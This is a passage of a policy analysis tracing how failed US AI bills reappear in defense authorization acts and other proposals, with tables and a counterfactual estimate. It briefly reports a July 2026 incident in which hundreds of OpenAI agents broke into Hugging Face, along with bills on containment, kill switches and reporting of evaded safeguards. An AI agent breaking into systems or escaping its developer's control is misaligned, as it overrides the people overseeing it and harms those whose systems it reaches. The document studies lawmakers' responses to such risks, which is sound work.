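Congress enacted part of one failed AI bill, Warner and Tillis's Secure AI Act, through the annual defense act in December 2024. The defense act gave a legal basis to the AI security center that the bill had proposed for the National Security Agency. The rest of the bill expired. Cantwell's bill to authorize the AI Safety Institute also expired, although its supporters had tried to attach it to the same defense act. Later defense bills also address AI testing and security, but only for the Pentagon and its suppliers, and mostly in provisions with no known source among the failed bills.

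### How provisions get in

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets military policy for a fiscal year, which begins on 1 October of the previous calendar year. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. Members don't like voting against it, partly because it contains measures such as the military pay raise and the renewal of expiring bonuses, both of which are in the Senate draft for fiscal year 2027 (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026). A provision in the act needs no floor time of its own, and a member who dislikes the provision may have to oppose the whole act to stop it.

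*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes the National Defense Authorization Act as one of the few bills Congress has to pass each year. It notes that the Nunn-Lugar program, which helped secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons, began as a proposed amendment to the act. The act can also carry whole bills on other subjects. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2025) has eight divisions, including complete authorization acts for the State Department, the intelligence agencies and the Coast Guard.

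The easiest way to get a provision into the defense bill is through a committee. The armed services committees write the first drafts, and the Senate committee does so in closed session, so a committee member can get a provision included before most of Congress has seen it. The intelligence committees write their own bill, which usually becomes a division of the defense act. Members outside these committees have to offer amendments. In the House, the Rules Committee decides which amendments get a vote, and in the Senate most amendments never get a vote.

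Leaders of the armed services committees then negotiate a final text with the party leaders, and both chambers vote on it. If a provision falls under another committee's jurisdiction, the negotiators usually ask that committee's senior members from both parties, and an objection from one of them can keep it out. In December 2025, the negotiators left out a ban on state AI laws after strong resistance in both parties, even though President Trump and leading Republicans in Congress wanted it, MeriTalk reported.

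### Fiscal 2025: the security center gets in

The Secure AI Act never left the Commerce Committee, but Warner chaired the Intelligence Committee, which oversees the NSA. By 3 June 2024, about a month after he introduced the act, that committee's own bill contained his section on the security center almost word for word, as AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024) shows. The changes were tiny, such as "test bed" for "test-bed" and "if" for "provided that". In July, the Congressional Record (2024) printed the intelligence bill as a "division" with a blank for its letter, ready to insert into another act. The bill became Division F of the defense act.

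The final version, in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")*, is much shorter. In the table, "counter-AI" means techniques for manipulating an AI system or extracting information about it.

| Provision | Secure AI Act, May 2024 | Senate intelligence bill, June 2024 | Enacted, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA must establish the center within 90 days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
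| Guidance against counter-AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Promoting secure use of AI in national security systems and the defense industry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Subsidized test bed for company and academic researchers | Yes | Yes | Gone |
| Access for outside researchers to companies' models, with the companies' consent | Yes | Yes | Gone |
| Coordination with the AI Safety Institute | Yes | Yes | Gone |
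| Closing the center | No rule | No rule | Allowed after three years, with a report to Congress six months before |

The enacted definition of counter-AI and the two surviving duties match Warner's text word for word. The Secure AI Act itself failed, but its security center became law in substance. Its incident database and its work on the AI supply chain did not. The act would probably still count as a failure under GovTrack's one-third rule, since only part of one of its three operative sections survived.

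The law changed less than this history suggests, because the center already existed and was already performing both duties that survived. Federal News Network's *Here are the key tech workforce provisions in the 2025 intel authorization* (2024) reports that the NSA opened the center in September 2023 and that the center had published guidance on deploying AI securely before Congress acted. The test bed would have been new, and it was the part of the section closest to outside testing of frontier models because it would have let independent researchers study proprietary models in a secure environment.

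The failed bill therefore contributed some protection from closure. The NSA's director cannot close the center before late December 2027, and after that must explain any closure to the intelligence committees.

### The institute stays out

Supporters of AI legislation expected the same defense act to be their last chance before the 118th Congress ended. According to National Law Review's *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025), the compromise text released on 7 December left out many AI bills. One of them was Cantwell's S. 4178, which she reported to the full Senate eleven days later, after the defense act was settled.

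Each proposal would have given a legal basis to an existing office with little power over companies, and each had sponsors from both parties. Jurisdiction probably explains much of the difference in outcome. Warner could put the security center into a bill that his own committee was writing. The institute fell under the Commerce Committee, whose senior Republican at the time, Ted Cruz, was among the senators who resisted attaching S. 4178. Cantwell chaired that committee, but it doesn't write the defense act, so she needed others to agree.

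The negotiators also removed the clause directing the security center to coordinate with the institute, which would have named the institute in statute. They may have wanted to avoid recognizing the institute in law. But they cut the test bed too, so they may only have been limiting the center to the work it already did.

### Fiscal 2026: provisions from the committees

The 2026 act contains nearly two dozen AI provisions, according to Basumallik and colleagues. Four concern model assessment, AI security or planning for advanced AI.

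| Section | What it requires | Main deadline | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | A security policy for the Pentagon's AI systems, covering data poisoning, jailbreaks and unauthorized access | 180 days after enactment | None known |
| 1513 | A security framework for AI that the Pentagon buys, with rules for contractors | Progress report by 16 June 2026 | Senate Armed Services draft, July 2025 |
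| 1533 | A team to develop a standard assessment of the AI models the Pentagon uses | Framework by June 2027; assessments by January 2028 | Senate Armed Services draft, July 2025 |
| 1535 | An AI Futures Steering Committee to plan for advanced AI | Report by 31 January 2027 | "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in a committee draft |

The entry for section 1512 comes from Legis1. Mondaq's *AI Implications in Senate and House Committees' Versions of FY 2026 NDAA* describes early versions of the assessment team and the security framework. Akin's *House/Senate Defense Committees Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bills* describes the steering committee under its original name.

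None of the four provisions has an obvious source among the failed frontier AI bills. Hawley's S. 2938 came too late to be the source for the assessment team, because the Senate committee had approved its draft on 9 July 2025, more than two months before he introduced the bill. Romney's S. 5616 was early enough and also called for a standard evaluation, but of weapons and cyber risks before a model's release. Section 1533 covers performance, documentation, security and ethical principles for models the military already uses, so the committee could have written it without drawing on Romney's bill.

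The House intelligence bill for 2026, U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 5167* (2025), had a section headed "AI security playbook", which is a more plausible candidate for reuse. The Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act, from Todd Young and Mark Kelly, would have the NSA find vulnerabilities in advanced AI and issue guidance against theft and sabotage, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*. The two proposals clearly overlap in subject, but that is not enough to establish reuse. Young and Kelly sit on the Intelligence Committee, so they could use the same route as Warner.

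It's also unclear how much the four enacted provisions will accomplish. Section 1533 requires assessments only of systems with at least 500 users a year in the Defense Department, and it exempts systems used solely for research and testing. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems might have only a few users. The section could require an assessment of a writing assistant with thousands of users but not of a model that helps thirty analysts plan cyberattacks.

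The steering committee has an unusually ambitious task for a defense act. It must propose a policy for governing systems that approach or reach artificial general intelligence, and forecast how rivals will use theirs. Yet the law requires only one report and a meeting every three months, and gives the committee no staff or budget of its own. The committee was due to be set up by 1 April 2026 and expires at the end of 2027, but by the end of June 2026 there was no public indication of whether it existed.

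Section 1513 is the only one of the four clearly aimed at companies. The department must change its purchasing rules, or take a similar step, to make its security practices binding on contractors that develop or host AI. It must also weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already indicated his preference by declaring that "speed wins" in a January 2026 memo.

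### Fiscal 2027: two drafts and no final text

The House passed its version of the 2027 act on 22 July 2026 by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate committee had approved a different text in June by 18 to 9, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. Senate Democrats then blocked debate on the act because of disputes over military action involving Iran and the size of the budget. The vote to proceed was 50–46, short of the 60 needed, and the Senate withdrew the motion on 23 July.

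In November, MeriTalk expected the Senate to return to the act after the elections. As of 1 December, the chambers had not released an agreed text. Lau and colleagues described members circulating revised language on AI chip exports to China, which House leaders of both parties wanted in the final act. A scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive had given the chip bills new momentum. None of the four bills that Lau and colleagues named concerned model testing or AI incident reporting.

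The drafts do contain a few provisions on those subjects:

- The House text would create a program to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department. It was section 1501 in the House Armed Services Committee's subcommittee draft.
- The Senate committee's text would put the department's review process for autonomous weapons and AI into law, including testing requirements and a central repository for incident reports, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026).
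- The Senate text would also require security standards for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

Both chambers' bills include some form of incident tracking, so the final act probably will too. These provisions may derive from the Warner-Tillis bill, but they cover the military's own systems, and incident tracking is so common in cybersecurity that the committees could have thought of it without an AI bill.

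Other members filed amendments. In June, Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican, filed one to the House bill. U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would have the Defense Secretary give AI contractors nonbinding advice on spies and disloyal employees. In the Senate, Adam Schiff and Jim Banks filed an amendment on collaboration against AI security risks. The U.S. Senate record lists it as "ordered to lie on the table", meaning it was available for a vote but hadn't had one. A stand-alone bill with nearly the same title, U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), appeared on 23 July, the day the defense bill stalled.

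### S. 5601 and the Pentagon's suppliers

Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed stricter rules in September 2026. Their S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), a company would have 72 hours from discovery to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behavior by a model. It would also have to tell the department who has access to its weights and training, and certify at least every 90 days that its information is still accurate.

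Much of this seems very likely to come from a bill that had stalled only months before, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), S. 4656. Gillibrand, who also sponsored the later bill, introduced it on 2 June. It had the same 72-hour and seven-day deadlines, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, and it also covered stolen weights, evaded safeguards and unauthorized actions by a model. The June bill had no $100 million threshold in its definition of a covered contractor. It would also have limited the military itself, for example by requiring a senior official's written approval before the Pentagon used AI for lethal targeting. Vincent's account of S. 5601 mentions no such limits.

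S. 5601 has not been attached to the defense act. Both chambers' drafts predate the bill, and there is no final text yet. A version of its reporting duty may still be under consideration, because Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* reports that Banks worked on legislation "in the NDAA" that would make AI contractors report possible insider threats. S. 5601 will expire with this Congress if negotiators leave it out of the defense act and it doesn't pass separately.

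### What a provision loses on the way

The security center is the only provision in this table that can be traced from a failed bill into a defense act. The other rows compare proposals on the same subject, but this does not mean that one came from the other.

| Subject | Bill for developers or the public | Defense or intelligence version | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security research | Secure AI Act: test bed and model access for outsiders | Security center, enacted without either | NSA |
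| Model evaluation | S. 5616: before the release of any covered model | Section 1533, enacted: models the Pentagon uses | Defense Department |
| Incident tracking | Secure AI Act: public database, open to reports from companies and researchers | House text for 2027: program for the department's systems | Defense Department |
| Urgent reports | FRONTIER Act: every frontier developer | S. 5601, not attached: suppliers with deals of at least $100 million | Large contractors |

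Committee jurisdiction encourages this narrowing. In the Senate, a bill that imposes a duty on every developer goes to the Commerce Committee, as S. 5616 and S. 2938 did. The Senate sent Gillibrand's June bill to Armed Services, which writes the defense act, because the bill concerns the Pentagon and its suppliers. A sponsor who wants to use the defense act therefore has a good reason to limit a bill to contractors from the start.

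Suppose thieves copy the weights of the newest model from Marlow, the invented developer, while it has a $150 million Pentagon contract. Under S. 5601, Marlow would have to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours. With a $60 million contract, it would not have to report the theft under the bill, although the stolen model would be just as dangerous. The FRONTIER Act's reporting duty would not depend on Marlow's customers.

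Few companies build frontier models, and most of them want to sell to the Pentagon. In 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies. A rule for large suppliers could therefore reach much of the industry. S. 5601 also calls for details about employees' access to models, which the state laws don't require.

The weakness of S. 5601 is that its reporting requirement depends on Pentagon contracts, which either the company or the Pentagon can end. The department's May 2026 agreements with eight technology companies excluded Anthropic after a dispute over how the military could use Anthropic's models. S. 5601 would not require Anthropic, which built Mythos, to report anything if it no longer had a large enough Pentagon contract.

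## Drafters' accounts and the counterfactual

Matching texts can show that a drafter probably used an earlier bill, but not what the drafter would have written without it. Sponsors and advocates have given some accounts of where provisions came from, and these can support three different views: that failed bills supply ready text and experienced people, that later provisions would have come from other sources anyway, or that a failed bill can make good legislation less likely.

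### What sponsors and advocates say

Most of these accounts come from press releases, which are written to win support for a bill. When Young and Cantwell reintroduced their bill on the AI Safety Institute in February 2026, the Office of Senator Young's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026) collected statements from supporters. In one, the Center for Data Innovation says it "previously supported this bill", so part of the 2024 coalition returned along with the text. The sponsors also credited older sources. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* reports that they wanted the bill to fit the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law on chip manufacturing and research, and the advice of the National AI Advisory Committee.

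The FRONTIER Act's sponsors have mostly given general reasons for it. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte cites catastrophic risk and "clear rules of the road", and neither he nor his cosponsor Scott Franklin names an earlier federal bill.

Advocates have said more. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which endorsed H.R. 9497, also wrote entire bills for members of Congress to use. It announced the first on 9 April 2024 (Center for AI Policy, 2024). According to CAIP's *Model Legislation*, the bill covered permits for AI development, hardware monitoring, civil liability, a new government office and emergency powers, and congressional offices were welcome to use "part or all" of it. Several bills could draw on a private draft like this, which is not itself a failed bill.

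In a 2025 fundraising post, CAIP's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, counted 406 meetings with congressional offices and wrote that three offices had accepted CAIP's edits to their bills, such as stronger powers for a safety office. He said that naming the offices would breach Washington norms, so outsiders can't check the claim against any text. He also told readers that CAIP would close unless it raised more money within 30 days. The claim is believable, because offices often take suggestions from outside groups, but it is weak evidence about any particular provision.

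Green-Lowe also wrote that CAIP had submitted fifteen proposals for the fiscal 2026 defense and spending bills, but he had no results to report at the time. Some of the AI provisions in that year's defense act have no known source and could have come from one of these proposals.

Like CAIP's 2024 draft, Romney's S. 5616 proposed a new office and checks on hardware customers. But Green-Lowe complained that S. 5616 dealt only with weapons-related misuse and ignored the risk of an AI system whose goals conflict with human values. If Romney's staff used CAIP's draft, they left out a part that its author considered very important.

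The 2025 edition is closer to the FRONTIER Act. Green-Lowe had revised it to appeal to Republicans, with mandatory private audits, a small government office to check the auditors, and emergency powers. The FRONTIER Act has the same three elements. However, CAIP's office could block any release after an unsatisfactory audit, while the FRONTIER Act requires an imminent catastrophic risk before a release can be blocked. CAIP is therefore another possible source of the House auditing scheme.

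Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), another advocacy group, called S. 5616 a "bipartisan launchpad for action next Congress", according to MacKenzie, in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) acknowledged that the bill came too late to pass and called it a "vital blueprint for action in 2025". In the two years since, the only wording from S. 5616 known to have reappeared is in two definitions in S. 2938, including that of "deploy".

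State legislators claim some credit for federal proposals. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, told a December 2026 panel that states test approaches and give Congress examples to build on, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

| Speaker | Claim | Interest | Supporting document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross's office | Her 2024 incident bill went into the April 2026 package | Credit for Ross | Her 2024 bill, whose incident study also reappears in her June 2026 bill |
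| Hassan's office | S. 5616 grew out of the April 2024 framework | Credit for the sponsors | The framework |
| Young and Cantwell | S. 3952 is a revised version of their 2024 bill | Momentum for the bill | Both texts |
| Trahan's office | The June 2026 draft would federalize three state laws | Support from Democrats | Definitions shared with SB 53 |
| SB 53's supporters | The bill's foundation was California's expert report | An authoritative source | The report's recommendations |
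| Green-Lowe, CAIP | Three offices accepted CAIP's edits | Donations | None public |
| Carson, ARI | S. 5616 would help the next Congress to act | Passing AI safety laws | None; a prediction |
| Fiefia | States supply examples for Congress | Keeping state powers | State wording in the FRONTIER Act |

The best-documented claims come from sponsors describing their own earlier work and from Trahan's office crediting the states. None of the speakers says that a later drafter with no connection to a failed bill reused it. Such reuse may still happen, since staff rarely explain in public how they wrote a bill.

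### Ready text and experienced people

Green-Lowe argues for writing bills before they can pass. Congress may ignore a subject for years and then act suddenly after a disaster, and he wants members to already have a familiar plan when that happens. He thinks one such moment came in spring 2023, when warnings from Sam Altman and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio alarmed Congress. In his view, the AI safety movement wasted the opportunity because it had no concrete policy to offer and no network of advocates. In the discussion under *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025), another post in the same series, he said CAIP's strategy was mainly to "get the legislation ready" and prepare for a crisis.

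A bill that has been through committee offers more than a private draft because members have amended it, groups have taken positions on it, and staff have heard the objections. Green-Lowe reports that congressional offices often asked him what some other group thought of CAIP's policy. Cantwell's staff could have answered that question for S. 4178 by pointing to the more than 45 organizations that had urged Congress to pass it.

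He also argued that Congress should settle emergency powers in advance. Otherwise, he expected the government to react too strongly, or too weakly because officials didn't know what they were allowed to do. The improvised suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 fits that warning fairly well.

The best example of a failed bill brought back by a crisis is S. 3312, the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, which John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced in November 2023. It expired with the 118th Congress. By September 2026, Thune was majority leader and was revising it with Klobuchar and Cruz, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

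Their draft would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) adds that the senators were discussing limits on state law and a role for federal courts in blocking unsafe models. Neither outlet identifies a clause that survives from 2023. The failed bill's clearest legacy is the partnership between its sponsors, one of whom now largely controls what the Senate votes on.

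Some House members have also kept working on the issue. Don Beyer cosponsored Ross's 2024 incident bill, and Nathaniel Moran drafted one of the 2026 reporting bills. They are two of the three chairs of a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, according to Lau and colleagues. The caucus plans to help write bills and to advise Congress after AI incidents.

The events of summer 2026 are a problem for Green-Lowe's argument, because Congress had an opening and plenty of legislative text but still passed nothing. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trump called the warnings a "hoax", and Reuters thought a bill was unlikely to become law even if Congress approved it. Green-Lowe himself said Congress failed to pass even the more modest AI bills of 2023 and 2024 because of wars, leadership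 fights, the budget and the election. If he is right, the lack of text was a minor problem in 2023 too.

Sponsors can also test a proposal without a bill having to fail first. In June 2026, Obernolte said he was releasing his discussion draft to hear from experts and the public before introducing it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The bill that followed seven weeks later differed substantially from the draft.

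### Common sources and events

The rival explanation is that failed bills and later laws both draw on a small stock of ideas, so a later drafter would have found the same provision without the failed bill. That stock includes Executive Order 14110, the companies' safety policies and California's expert report. The Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* says that CAIP's draft corresponds to one part of an earlier 284-page action plan by the firm Gladstone AI, which had contacted more than 45 government offices, nonprofits and AI laboratories.

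The people involved overlap, as do the documents. Bengio, whose warnings had alarmed Congress in 2023, and Markus Anderljung of the Center for Governance of AI both reviewed a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Similar laws are to be expected when the same few experts advise several governments.

International comparisons support this explanation. CSIS found that four measures, including a published safety framework, recur in both American and foreign texts. Foreign legislators are unlikely to have taken them from obscure US Senate bills. CSIS also found that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. On that evidence, existing company practice predicts the content of the enacted laws better than any failed federal bill does.

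A failed bill could still have influenced a later text that shares its source. Gladstone's plan runs to 284 pages, and somebody had to choose which parts to turn into law. A staff member might learn of an idea from a bill and then look up the original report. The later text would then cite the report, and readers wouldn't see the bill's influence.

### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). Members of Congress responded with proposals within weeks. If events produce provisions with no contribution from failed bills, these proposals should be new or come from bills that were already advancing.

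| Proposal after the incident | Made public | Closest earlier text |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran): developers must be able to shut systems down | 23 July | SB 1047, a vetoed state bill |
| Containment language for the FRONTIER Act (Subramanyam) | 24 August | No failed federal bill |
| Ban on "superintelligence" (Sanders and Casar) | 3 September | No failed federal bill |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer and Lawler): NIST guidelines for discovering and controlling AI agents | 9 September | No failed federal bill |
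| Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz's draft | September | S. 3312, failed |

The third column covers only the bills discussed so far, so an obscure precursor may be missing. Still, only one of the five proposals clearly revives a failed federal bill. The Kill Switch Act appeared in the same month as the hack, and *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presents it as a response. Its sponsors either already had a text or wrote one very quickly, in which case an old bill would have saved them little time.

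The request to add containment language is a good test because it has a definite date and cause. After the incident, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who cosponsors the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add language on model containment and have the committee vote on the bill in September, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Containment broadly means keeping a model inside the systems where its developer runs it, including during testing.

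None of the failed federal bills contains a clear precursor. S. 5616 dealt with weapons and cyber risks, and its cybersecurity standards for model weights would have protected against theft, not against a model escaping. The Secure AI Act and Ross's 2024 bill concerned tracking flaws and incidents. Cantwell's bill would have funded research and testing but would not have required developers to contain anything.

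Other bills come closer to a containment rule. Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 would have the government test for loss of control, but that bill has stalled, not failed. SB 1047 would have required a way to shut a model down. CAIP's model bill would have let the government act against a system that was, in the words of Green-Lowe's post, "escaping from human control". All three address what happens when control fails, whereas a containment rule would try to prevent that failure.

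The hack explains this provision much better than the failed bills do. Subramanyam still needed a bill to amend, and he had one because Obernolte and Trahan had published their draft a month before the hack. That supports having a text ready, but theirs was a current bill with active sponsors, not a failed one. Even so, the September vote Subramanyam wanted didn't happen.

### How a failed bill can do harm

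A failed bill might also leave later legislators worse off, for instance by spreading a poor definition. The figure of 10^26 operations now appears in federal bills, state laws and Utah's HB 286, which Fiefia wrote and which failed in 2026. The figure comes from Biden's executive order, so the failed bills at most helped to make it standard. Drafters have a reason to keep a familiar number, because changing it invites an argument. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computation, all these bills and laws could fail to cover them.

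A bill can also provoke opposition that outlasts it. In the discussion under *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, one commenter argued that the Biden administration's adoption of AI safety policies had made Republicans lastingly hostile to a subject that used to be fairly neutral. Green-Lowe agreed in part, but he had found in 2025 that Republican staff weren't hostile to reducing catastrophic risks. He concluded that advocates should get sponsors from both parties before pushing a policy. All eight federal proposals of 2023 to 2025 had sponsors from both parties, so they should have caused less hostility than Biden's executive order did.

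Detailed text gives opponents specifics to attack. The critic Chilson wrote that the emergency powers in CAIP's draft would last six months. Green-Lowe, in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, replied that they would lapse after two months without the president's approval. An outline with no duration would have avoided that dispute but been less useful to a drafter.

The White House told Utah's Senate leader in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "unfixable". The bill, which had cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. The White House's opposition killed the bill but doesn't seem to have hurt its sponsor, Fiefia. Four months later, he beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, and he plans to bring the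 bill back.

Reuse could do the most serious harm through preemption. If Congress takes a weak rule from an old bill and forbids states to go further, the public could end up with less protection than if nobody had written the bill. LawAI argued in a commentary that most proposed AI legislation is poor, and that "a random draw from the congressional hat" would probably be worse than the state laws on offer. The June 2026 discussion draft, for example, would have stopped states from requiring tests before a model's release, according to Insurance Journal. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers opposed the draft's three-year freeze on state laws, and Fiefia told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

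However, the draft's rules for developers came largely from the states, so no failed federal bill supplied the weak standard. The criticism may also have contributed to Trahan's decision to spare stronger state laws in her rewrite, which she outlined on 19 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The harm is still possible in principle, but the best evidence for it concerns an executive order, a private draft and a pending bill.

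### Estimating the difference a bill makes

A failed bill's counterfactual contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if nobody had written it. A rough calculation helps to separate this from reuse. It needs four numbers:

- P1, the chance that the provision, or one that works as well, appears in a later text, given the failed bill;
- P0, the same chance if nobody had written the failed bill;
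- E, the chance that the later text becomes law;
- T, the number of months by which the failed bill speeds up enactment, if the provision would have appeared anyway.

Suppose that an enacted provision stays in force for 100 months, a little over eight years, and that each month saved adds one more. The contribution, in expected months in force, is then:

E × [(P1 − P0) × 100 + P0 × T]

The first part covers provisions that exist only because of the failed bill, and the second covers provisions that would have become law anyway, but later.

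All the numbers below are illustrative guesses. E is 0.2 throughout, far above the rate for a typical failed bill, on the assumption that Congress has a real chance of passing a large AI law. The reintroduced bill is the one authorizing the AI Safety Institute, and P0 is for a world without either chamber's 2024 version. The copied definition is of "deploy". The provision with a common source is the FRONTIER Act's duty to report incidents, which comes from state law.

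| Case | P1 | P0 | T | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reintroduced bill | 0.90 | 0.50 | 6 | 0.2 × (40 + 3) | 8.6 months |
| Copied definition | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.1 | 0.2 × (1 + 0.098) | 0.2 months |
| Provision with a common source | 0.80 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.2 × (2 + 0.78) | 0.6 months |

The evidence of shared text is strongest for the copied definition of "release", but that definition contributed the least to S. 2938. Any bill that regulates the release of models has to define the term, so without S. 5616 the drafters of S. 2938 would have written another definition that worked about as well. Copying it saved them perhaps three days. A long list of matching phrases can therefore be good evidence of copying but little evidence of what the earlier bill achieved.

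The estimate for the reintroduced bill is much less certain. The next table changes one number at a time and keeps the others as they were.

| Number changed | Lower result | Higher result |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | 2.0 months, if 0.85 | 14.2 months, if 0.20 |
| P1 | 4.6 months, if 0.70 | 10.6 months, if 1.00 |
| E | 2.2 months, if 0.05 | 17.2 months, if 0.40 |
| T | 8.0 months, if 0 | 10.4 months, if 24 |

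The chance of enactment (E) affects the total about as much as P0 does, but it applies equally with and without the failed bill, so it doesn't change the failed bill's share of the credit. With the original numbers, the 2024 bills account for 43/93, or about 46 percent, of the provision's expected time in force, whether E is 0.05 or 0.40. P0 matters most for judging a failed bill as a template, because changing it to 0.85 cuts that share to 11 percent and changing it to 0.20 raises it to 78 percent.

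It is also the hardest number to estimate, because nobody can observe a Congress in which the 2024 bills never existed. There are reasons to set it high for the institute, which was already operating and which both administrations wanted to keep in some form. MeriTalk reports that Obernolte was planning his own bill on the center at about the time Young and Cantwell reintroduced theirs. But his interest may have come from working on the 2024 House bill, and he might not have taken up the subject without it.

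The formula leaves out a benefit Green-Lowe would emphasize, that an old bill's coalition might improve the later bill's chances of passing. If E is 0.20 with the 2024 bills and 0.15 without them, the contribution of the reintroduced bill rises from 8.6 to about 11 months.

The result can also be negative. Suppose the 2023 licensing framework alarmed enough people to cut the chance of a licensing provision in a later bill from 0.10 to 0.05. With E at 0.2 and no time saved, the framework's contribution would be 0.2 × (−5), a loss of one month, which opponents of licensing would consider a gain.
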